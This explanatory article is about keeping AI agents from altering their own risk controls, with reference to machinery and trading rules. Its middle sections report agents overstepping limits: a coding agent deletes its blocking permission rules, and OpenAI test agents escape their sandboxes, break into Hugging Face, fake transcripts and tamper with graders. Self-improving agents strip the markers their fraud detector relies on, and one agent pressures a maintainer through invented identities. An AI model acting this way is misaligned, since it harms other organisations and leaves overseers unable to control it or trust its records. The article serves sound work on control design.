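# Keeping AI systems from changing their own risk controls: outside authority over control settings and its limits

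## What it means to keep a system from changing its own controls

Organisations that let software act for them usually limit what it may do. For example, a bank caps the sum a program can transfer without a further check, and a manufacturer fits a robot with an emergency stop. Such limits are useful only while they stay as someone set them. Machinery rules, trading rules and AI law therefore share the principle that a system may act within its limits, but only a named party outside the system may change them.

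The idea goes back to separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a payment must not also approve it. The rule began in accounting and later entered modern security standards, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). AI agents raise the same issue for software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. Companies began to deploy far more agents in 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026). A conventional payment program does only what its code provides for, but an agent that can write files and run code may be able to change the file that holds its own spending limit.

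### A purchasing agent and its controls

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares offers and places orders. It may spend up to €500 per order and €2,000 per day. An order that would exceed either cap waits until someone on a list of approvers accepts it. A log records every order, every approval and every change to these settings. The finance director decides the two amounts and the names on the list.

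*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, uses the same two components, but only for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft doesn't cover a company's financial losses, though the same terms can describe them. For the purchasing agent, the harm is money spent on the wrong goods, on duplicates or on fraud. The caps reduce the severity of that harm, and the approval step reduces its probability, at least for large orders, because a person may notice what the agent missed.

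ISO's international guideline *Risk management* (2018) describes risk treatment as selecting and implementing options for addressing a risk. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment* page reproduces a list of options from another international standard, ISO/IEC 27000. The options include dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood or consequences, sharing it with another party, and keeping it by informed choice. Another option is taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, as the company did when it deployed the agent. With the caps in place, the company keeps a risk of up to €2,000 a day by informed choice. The list comes with a warning that treatment can create new risks; here, the approval step may delay an urgent spare part over a weekend.

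A risk control is one of the measures that risk treatment puts in place. The ISO definition covers any process, policy, device or practice that maintains or modifies risk, and the EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces it for the railways in its *Control* entry. For an AI system, it is more useful to define a control narrowly as a measure that lowers a risk the system poses, such as a spending cap, an approval step, a filter, a monitor or a stop function.

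Most controls have settings. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *control parameter* as the variable part of a control, which an organisation sets by assigning a value or choosing one from a list. Its entry for *assignment operation* gives two examples, a list of roles to notify and a frequency of testing. The purchasing agent's control parameters are the €500, the €2,000 and the names of the approvers. The distinction between a control and its parameter matters because a changed parameter can be harder to detect than a deleted control. If someone deletes the check on order size, a test order of €600 will reveal it. If someone changes 500 to 5,000, the check still runs, passes small orders and rejects very large ones, and the €600 order goes through just as it would if the finance director had raised the limit.

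The word "parameter" also has an unrelated meaning. An AI model's parameters are numbers learned in training rather than set one by one. Most are weights, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Weights play a large part in determining the model's output for a given input. Configuration, by contrast, means the settings that software reads when it starts or runs, including permissions, the tools the agent can call, the accounts it can use, and the standing instructions it receives.

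Self-modification is any change an AI system makes to its own weights, code, memory, configuration or permissions. Much of it is harmless, and some products are designed to do it. For example, a purchasing agent that records which suppliers deliver late modifies its memory and makes better purchases as a result. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment. The principle concerns only changes that affect a risk control.

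That requires a line between the system and its controls, but the usual terminology doesn't provide one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system in its glossary as one or more models combined with other components, and includes content filters among the examples. On that definition, a filter is part of the system it restrains, so it makes little sense to ask whether the system can reach it. The term "controlled system" avoids this confusion because it means the AI system whose behaviour a control limits, considered apart from the control. The line is easy to draw for the purchasing agent, since the cap can sit in the company's payment software, but much harder where training has put the safety behaviour into the model's weights.

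### The principle in three parts

1. The controlled system cannot alter the control.
2. A named party outside the system sets the control's parameters.
3. Every change to the control leaves evidence.

"Cannot" in the first part means that the agent is unable to make the change. An instruction to leave the cap alone does not meet this requirement, however reliably the agent has complied so far. The agent may still ask for a change. For example, the purchasing agent may report that €500 no longer buys a box of printer cartridges, and the finance director may then raise the cap to €600. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for agents that improve themselves, has a similar rule: the agent may request authorisation, but it cannot modify the policy, the evaluator that judges it, the audit trail, the resource limits or the shutdown channel.

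The second part names the external authority, the only person, organisation or separate system that may change a control parameter. It covers cases that the first part does not, such as a clerk raising the cap because the approval step is a nuisance, where the agent itself has done nothing. The third part, the requirement for a record, applies to everyone, including the finance director. Without a record, no one can tell from a cap of €5,000 whether the director, the clerk or the agent set it.

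The purchasing agent can break the principle in several ways, and they differ in what they cost.

Suppose an AI agent that places orders raises its own limit per order from €500 to €5,000 and changes nothing else. It can now place a single €2,000 order without approval. The limit per order has failed, but because the daily cap is still in place, the most the agent can spend in a day without approval is unchanged.

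The agent adds itself to the list of approvers. Both caps keep their approved values, so a check that compares only those two numbers will not detect the change. But the agent can now approve its own orders above either cap, so neither cap limits anything. This is the worst of the three for the company's finances. If the list already contains another agent, the same problem can arise without any change to the list. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry analysis according to which people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can in effect do so by passing requests to one another, even when their duties are formally separate.

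Suppose the AI system turns off the log of payment orders. No money moves, and the spending caps and approval step remain in place, but the company loses its means of finding out about anything that happens next, including a change to the caps. If the payment software calculates the day's spending by adding up the orders in the log, the daily cap also stops working, because an empty log gives a total of zero.

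Technical proposals often take the first part as given. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a method for adjusting what an agent may do as the evidence about it changes. Its evaluation assumes that the agent cannot alter the applicable policy, the boundary of its own authority, the authorisation decisions or the paths through which its actions must pass. The paper calls this "governance-plane integrity" and states that the method does not by itself guarantee it. This is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but a good result for such a method holds only where somebody else has made the assumption true.

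The principle has no common legal name. "Control integrity" is a descriptive label for the legal idea that a system must not be able to override the constraints on it. "External parameter authority" describes a second legal idea, that power over a control's settings belongs to a designated party outside the system. Recital 73 of the AI Act uses neither label, but it expresses the first idea in its call for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override.

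### Integrity and adequacy

NIST's glossary defines integrity in several ways, one of which, for information, is that data has changed only in a specified and authorised manner. Its entry for *system integrity* requires freedom from unauthorised manipulation, "whether intentional or accidental". Control integrity similarly means that a risk control is in its approved state and that only those entitled to change it have done so. An agent that resets the cap breaks control integrity whether it does so to get a bigger budget or while tidying up a configuration file.

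Adequacy is a different property. A control is adequate if, in its approved state, it does enough about the risk. For example, a fraudulent supplier might offer toner at an attractive price and never deliver it. If the agent places four orders of €490 each with this supplier on Monday, each order is under the €500 limit and the €1,960 total is under the €2,000 limit, so no order needs approval and no approver sees one. The log records all four correctly. The company loses €1,960 even though every control is intact and every parameter has the value the finance director gave it.

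An auditor who checked only whether anyone had tampered with the controls would find no fault with this company. Engineers draw a similar distinction between verification and validation, which the Singapore Consensus glossary phrases as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" The parallel is loose, because verification concerns whether a system meets its specification, while integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it since. But neither shows whether what somebody specified or approved was any good. The ISO definition of a control also notes that controls may not always have the effect people intended or assumed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that when companies that sell control software run their own automation under it, this is no evidence that the controls are correct, since "a flawed mechanism applied to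 oneself is still flawed".

A better control would have helped. If the finance director had required approval for the first order from any new supplier, a person would have reviewed the first €490 order. Lowering the daily cap to €1,000 would have let only two of the orders through and cut the loss to €980, but it would also have interrupted legitimate purchasing more often. Choosing such controls requires judgement about suppliers, staff time and money, and protecting the existing settings does not replace that judgement.

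Integrity does not prevent a loss like this, but it limits its size. While both caps hold, the agent cannot spend more than €2,000 a day without a person's approval. If the fraud continues at the same rate all week, the company loses €9,800, just under the €10,000 ceiling. That is a bad loss, but the finance director could have worked out the maximum beforehand and decided to accept it. Once the agent can change the caps, there is no maximum to work out. The company made an informed choice to keep a certain amount of risk, and an agent that raises its own cap remakes that choice on the company's behalf.

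The two properties can also conflict. Suppose that after the second toner order the agent notices that nothing has arrived and lowers its own cap to €100. The third and fourth orders now wait for approval, and the company may save €980. The agent has still violated the first part of the principle by altering a control, even though the company is better off. There are two reasons for such a strict rule. A tighter limit can also do harm, for example if the next order is for the spare part that keeps a cold store running, and an agent that can write 100 into that field can generally write 5,000 there as well. One can still reasonably object that the rule is too strict, especially where the company can let the agent lower the cap without letting it raise the cap. An authority can approve certain changes in advance, such as any reduction of the cap, and build the control so that it accepts only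 those. The agent could also decline to place the third order and report the supplier, which requires no power over its controls.

### Stopping a system, and keeping outsiders out

"Control" without "a" or "the" often means something broader than a risk control. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. The AI Act treats stopping a system as part of human oversight. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a specification that covers related questions, such as whether people can observe a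 system's state and how control passes from one party to another.

A company can have a stop button without applying the principle. Its purchasing agent may halt as soon as anyone presses the button but still be free to edit its own spending caps until then. If the agent raises its caps at nine in the morning and somebody notices at five, the button can prevent further overspending but can't recover what was spent that day. A company can also have caps that the agent cannot change but no quick way to switch the agent off. The principle covers the stop button too, because a stop function is itself a risk control. An agent that disables its own stop button violates the first part of the principle in the same way as one that raises its caps.

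Protection against outside attackers overlaps more with the principle. Bengio and colleagues define the security of an AI system as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks. If a thief uses the finance director's password to raise the cap, control integrity is lost because someone without the right to change the control has changed it, though the agent has done nothing. Conversely, an agent can raise its cap with credentials the company issued to it, leaving no intruder for the security team to find. Some attacks use the agent, as when a supplier hides an instruction in a price list and the agent raises the cap in response. The first part of the principle helps here regardless of who wrote the instruction, since an agent that cannot change the cap cannot change it at a stranger's request. The supplier in the toner fraud used none of these methods and only sent four invoices,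 which the company paid.

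## How AI systems come to change their own controls

AI systems have come to change their own controls by five routes, and the purchasing agent could take any of them:

1. The agent writes to a setting within its reach. It opens the file that holds the €500 limit and changes the number. All it needs is permission to edit that file, which the company may have granted for other work. The file then differs from the approved version, and a log of edits, if there is one, names the agent.
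2. The agent acquires the rights of someone who may change the setting, for example by finding the finance director's password. The log then attributes the change to the finance director, so there is a trace, but it points to the wrong person.
3. The agent alters the component that measures or grades it. For example, it edits the program that adds up the day's spending so that the total stays low. The error shows only when someone compares the total with another source, such as a bank statement.
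4. The agent gets a person or another AI to approve the change. It needs a way to reach the approver and a request that the approver will accept. What remains afterwards is a valid approval that looks like any other.
5. The agent edits its own code in a self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly rewrites itself and keeps the versions that score well. Some part of the control has to lie in the code that it may rewrite. The change is visible as a difference between two versions, provided that somebody keeps the old one.

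How a system changes a control doesn't reveal why. The change can be an accident, such as when a clean-up of old files resets a cap. The system can also remove a control because it blocks a task the system is trying to finish. Or it might respond to the control itself, for example by switching off a monitor that was blocking nothing. If tampering is a means to finish the task, it should appear where controls get in the way and be rare elsewhere. A system that acted against monitoring itself would do so whether or not the monitor was in the way, and would have a reason to hide it.

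### Settings within reach

*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026) describes a case from routine work, in which Bosch was preparing fixes for two open-source projects with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bosch had blocked the command that sends code out in order to review everything before it left the computer. The agent told Bosch to approve the command when prompted, but no prompt appeared because the block took precedence. Bosch then asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now", meaning that the agent could run the necessary command itself. The agent deleted the two rules behind the block, said so, sent both sets of changes and offered to restore the rules afterwards.

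The rules were in a settings file that the agent could edit with the same tool it used for source code. Bosch had set them by telling the agent to write them there. Two earlier bug reports, from November 2025 and January 2026, describe the same weakness, but the users who reported it were deliberately testing the permission system.

The agent removed the rules as a means to the task, and it hid nothing. It is less clear whether it acted without permission. Bosch was entitled to lift the block, and points out that the request can be read as a question or as an order. If it was an order, Bosch had approved the change. But the agent said it deleted the rules so that Bosch would get a prompt, and Bosch mentions no prompt before the code went out. This account comes from a single user, who runs a company in the field, and it isn't evidence of how often such things happen.

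A research system had tried something similar two years earlier. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a program that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The experiments needed more time, so this too was a means to the task. Other mishaps in the paper look more like accidents. One run kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened, and another filled almost a terabyte of storage by saving its state at every step. The researchers had run the system with little isolation from the rest of the computer, and they recommended much stricter limits.

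### A self-improving agent and its detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on, while the weights of the underlying language model stay fixed. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*) tried to use this process to reduce false reports. The agent sometimes claimed to have run a test it had never run and invented the output. The researchers had the software mark every real tool use in the log, and they scored each version with a function that used those markers to detect made-up tool use.

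Some versions removed the markers, although the researchers had told the system not to. Without the markers, the detection function reported success even though the underlying problem remained. The researchers discovered this by reading the code of a high-scoring version, which they could do only because the archive had kept it.

In a loop like this, it matters less than elsewhere whether a change was an accident or a means to the task. If a careless edit deletes the markers and the score goes up, the loop keeps that version and builds on it, as it would with a deliberate edit. More useful questions are which changes raise the score and whether the system can access the parts that produce it.

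### The OpenAI incident, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its own models.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

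The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access at about that time, but the people who later led the incident response did not know what the messages meant.

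On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until 4 July, when the service crashed under the load. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

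By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Two days later one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network, and said so publicly on 21 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model.

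The best figures on participation come from three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

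These numbers come from a limited investigation. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, and nearly everything the investigators reviewed dates from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

The investigation therefore did not cover 19 July, the day agents came closest to OpenAI's own controls, and the only account of that day is the company's. OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic. In one ExploitGym environment, an agent replaced parts of the running evaluation with its own, so agents controlled the endpoints that other agents were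 connecting to.

According to the technical report's list of events, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the secrets at 14:43 and took over the evaluation components, which were part of their own test, between 16:50 and 17:00, nearly five hours after the alert. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37.

### Stolen rights, altered scores and borrowed approval

For much of this period the agents went around controls without changing them. An agent that finds an unguarded way to the internet, for example, leaves the network rules as they were. Administrator rights are more serious because whoever holds them can rewrite the rules. The agents left obvious traces when they used such rights to create accounts, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that no person had set up. Other activity took place under the identities of OpenAI's own services, and unusual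 behavior by those identities triggered the alert on 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that used them might have been able to interfere with the monitor. OpenAI reports no such use. The agents read hundreds of secrets in one sweep, so they may not have been looking for these in particular.

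The agents put far more effort into the component that graded them. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. They did not simply submit these answers, because the published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what each agent had done, and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues describe how hundreds of agents then tried to get around this check by replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, falsifying the transcripts, and tampering with the grading itself. None of these approaches had produced a general method by 13 July. OpenAI's version of the scorer had never included the second check.

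The two reports differ on how this affected the records. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample expressed a clear interest in manipulating their transcripts, and 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked command output. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better fakes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if OpenAI means that nobody rewrote the logs afterwards. A log can accurately record what a command returned even if the agent arranged for the command to return something false, and such a log could still mislead anyone who relies on it as evidence.

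Approval played a smaller part, and the agents mostly sought it from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting in its written reasoning that the task did not extend to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although neither agent had the right to permit an attack. Some agents refused, and a few left the message board after noting that the activity was unethical.

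In a cybersecurity test reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer saw through this and refused. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises the report. The approval step protected other people's software, so the agent was not trying to loosen its own limits. But a finance director who receives several messages urging a higher spending cap is in much the same position as that maintainer.

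### What the agents were after

An accident is the least likely explanation for the OpenAI incident as a whole, because agents repeatedly noted in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task, and they planned the work over several days.

There is strong evidence that the agents were trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that some used riskier methods the longer they worked. It lists this persistence as one of four causes, along with cheating for a higher score, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. Training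 had rewarded some of this behaviour before the evaluation began.

The aim in targeting Hugging Face is less obvious. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, like many early accounts, instead describes a search for hidden answers, and OpenAI's technical report also emphasises the theft of solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the facts better, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

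The agents do not appear to have been reacting to oversight itself. In the cases the investigators saw, when the agents reasoned about falsified transcripts, they always focused on the automated scorer and never on deceiving people. They also made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, so anyone who read it could have found the whole plan. The investigators are not sure why. OpenAI likewise found "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The journalists Satter and Seetharaman asked whether that meant there had been some attempts, and OpenAI did not respond.

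Some agents came to put helping the group ahead of their own scores and the task OpenAI had given them. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help other agents. Agents that acted as recruiters looked for candidates with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

Experts disagreed over whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, even without any malicious aim. Hobbhahn's view is more useful to someone designing a control. A system that removes only the controls that block its task is still a problem, because a spending cap protects the company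 only when it blocks an order, which is also when removing the cap would help the system complete its task.

### What reduced safeguards do to the evidence

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its safeguards for the ExploitGym runs. Its production systems include classifiers that stop dangerous hacking, which would have prevented the test from measuring what the models could do. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of a security start-up, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal". The agents also worked without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they take effect. The monitors that read models' reasoning, which OpenAI already used for much of its other internal work, did not run on these evaluations.

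After the incident, OpenAI tested how much difference the production setup makes by measuring how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the production harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, and the production instructions can together reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another, and it does not say how often the models misbehaved to begin with.

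So the July figures are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack its surroundings. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. This is only a rough illustration, because the agents drew one another in and did not decide independently. But a takeover need not involve many agents. In its list of events, OpenAI mentions only one agent for each step in replacing the evaluation components on 19 July.

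OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test was generous because the company already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors used in its review. An alert also has to lead to a decision. In June, staff received an alert and identified the evaluation that triggered it, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI has since written new rules on stopping runs.

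Other developers have had similar incidents under similar conditions. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to IST, all the incidents it examined at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute happened with some safety classifiers off, nobody monitoring in real time, and some path to the internet. IST compared only tests that went wrong, so its findings can't show how dangerous those conditions are. The conditions clearly don't always lead to an incident. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, about one in 23,500. Earlier OpenAI models had given up when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox.

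Testing can also distort behaviour by leading an agent to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one run, the model reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the environment was staged and carried on. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may behave differently when it knows that a system is real, so a case like this is weak evidence of willingness to do harm. It is better evidence that an agent can misjudge whether a limit applies.

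Bosch's coding agent was a commercial product doing ordinary work with its usual safeguards, and it still deleted the rules that blocked it, because they were in a file it could edit. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured depends on similar protections, namely the instructions and software around the model. These are themselves controls with settings, so the difference lasts only as long as the agent cannot change them.

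## Machinery and trading rules that require outside control of settings

Lawmakers dealt with this problem in factories and stock markets before many companies used AI agents. From January 2027, EU machinery law will bar a machine from changing its own safety settings if the change could endanger someone. Since 2011, US trading rules have required the firm responsible for automated trades to keep control of the limits on them. Neither law covers the purchasing agent, because it has no moving parts and doesn't trade shares. Both are still useful models for such an agent, partly because they give authority over the settings to very different parties.

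### A ban on self-made changes, with and without a comma

Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists the health and safety requirements that a machine's design must meet. Point (d) of section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the machine's safety functions as part of its risk assessment. A safety function, such as slowing a robot arm when a person comes near, is meant to remove or reduce a risk that could grow if the function fails.

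Point (d) prohibits modifications to the "settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, including while the machine is learning, where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations. "Generated by" could describe either the settings or rules, or the modifications. Suppose the manufacturer has limited the arm to 250 millimetres per second near people, and the arm learns that it packs more boxes at 400. On the first reading, the ban protects only settings or rules that the machine or its operators created, so the arm could raise the manufacturer's limit without breaching point (d). On the second, the ban covers any hazardous change that the machine or an operator makes, including raising the limit.

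The same section later repeats the ban in a list of matters that need particular attention. Point (c) of that list requires designers to prevent "modifications to the settings or rules, generated by the machinery" or by operators. The comma ties "generated" to "modifications" rather than to "settings or rules", which supports the second reading. That reading also makes better sense of point (d), since it would be odd to have the manufacturer set the limits and then leave them unprotected.

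Both points are requirements for how the manufacturer builds the control system, so a line in the manual asking operators not to change the speed limit does not satisfy them. Annex III also ranks information for users last, after safe design and protective measures.

The ban applies to operators as well as to the machine, and the regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves it. That covers almost everyone who handles the machine after the sale, so the manufacturer is the external authority, though only by elimination. Because the definition depends on what people do and not on who employs them, a technician whom the manufacturer sends to adjust the arm is also an operator, and should not be able to raise the speed limit on the spot if that could endanger someone. On this reading, the manufacturer changes a limit by revising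 its risk assessment and supplying new safety software. Section 1.2.1 provides for such uploads by requiring a log of them.

The ban covers only changes that could lead to a hazardous situation, where a hazard means a potential source of injury or damage to health. The arm may still learn a better order for packing boxes, and an operator may set it up for a new box size. Even a change that ruins a day's production is outside the ban if it endangers nobody. The arm may also lower its own speed limit, unless moving slowly is itself dangerous, for instance because the arm then holds a hot part above a workbench for longer. This is more lenient than a rule under which a system may never alter a control, even to tighten it, but it requires the manufacturer to work out beforehand which changes are hazardous. The manufacturer does this in its risk assessment, which must include any hazards from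 the machine's intended learning that are foreseeable when it goes on sale.

Another point in the list covers unintended changes. The machine's parameters must not change "in an uncontrolled way" where that could be hazardous. If a power cut resets the arm's speed limit to the motor's top speed, the design fails the requirement, even though neither the machine's learning nor an operator made the change.

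### Keeping the machine correctable, and keeping records

Section 1.2.1 requires machines that develop their own behaviour to be correctable at all times so that they remain safe. Their manufacturers therefore cannot comply with the ban by permanently sealing the settings. They can meet both duties by keeping a way to change the settings that is unavailable to the machine and its operators. The ban does not cover safe changes, so operators can also make some corrections themselves, such as lowering a limit that has proved too high. These machines must also not act beyond their defined task and the space they are meant to move in.

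Section 1.1.9 also requires protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate" intervention in its software, and of any modification of the software or its configuration, so it must record the manufacturer's own updates too.

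Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software to remain available for five years after each upload. For machines that develop their own behaviour, data on how software-based safety systems reached their decisions must remain available for one year after collection. If the robot arm fails to slow down and injures a worker, and the authorities ask about it 14 months later, they can still find out which version of the safety software the arm was running. But the regulation no longer requires anyone to hold the data on why it did not slow down. Because the five-year period starts with an upload, it is also unclear how long a record must last if someone changes a setting without uploading anything.

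Both records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section does not give the injured worker or the factory owner a right to see them.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers may keep supplying machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date. In July 2026, the European Union moved most requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to machinery law. The European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amending text, reports that the amendment changes three articles of the regulation but not the wording of section 1.2.1. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment confirms the January start date.

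Manufacturers therefore have to work with the present wording for up to 18 months, with little official help. The Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a company that sells machine-safety software, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first chapters on 5 November 2026. These cover section 1.1.9 and two points of section 1.2.1, but not point (d). The editors had not yet agreed on the drafts about AI in safety functions.

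### Trading limits under "direct and exclusive control"

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, if they have direct access to an exchange or an alternative trading system. An alternative trading system matches orders but is not an exchange. Some of these firms had let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the firm's own identifier, without checking the orders first. Some relied only on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC (2010) calculated that a customer's malfunctioning program, sending 1,000 orders per second for 300 shares each at $20 per share, could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

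The rule requires automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market, so sending the order and cancelling it at once is not enough. Financial controls reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit threshold or the firm over a preset capital threshold, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Regulatory controls reject orders that would break other trading rules, such as orders for shares the customer may not trade.

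With one exception, the rule requires the broker-dealer to keep all of these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's non-binding *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the broker-dealer must be able to monitor the controls directly and that only it may adjust them during the trading day. A customer may not raise its own limit, and neither may another company in the broker-dealer's group.

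The broker-dealer has wide discretion in setting the dollar limits. It uses "reasonable business judgment", but must be prepared to show why it chose the amounts and how it checks that they remain appropriate. It may raise a limit after the limit has blocked an order if it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. The finance director does much the same when raising the purchasing agent's cap at the agent's request.

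The exception allows a broker-dealer to hand control of specific regulatory checks to another broker-dealer that has better information. Suppose a small firm's clients trade through a larger firm's exchange membership. The small firm knows its clients, so it can better tell which of them may not trade a certain share. The larger firm may give it control of that check by written contract, after a thorough review of whether it can do the job, but only if the small firm is not trading for its own account. The larger firm must keep reviewing how well the arrangement works, and it remains ultimately responsible. It can never hand over the financial controls, because they protect it and the market from the small firm's spending.

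A broker-dealer may also buy its tools from others, including the exchange, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker-dealer alone controls the settings. It has to investigate both points and can't just accept the supplier's word. The controls may even run on computers at the customer's premises, since the rule restricts who can change the settings and not where they are stored. The SEC staff warn that this arrangement makes compliance harder, because the broker-dealer must keep checking that the customer has not gained control of the settings.

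### Limits set by the trading venue

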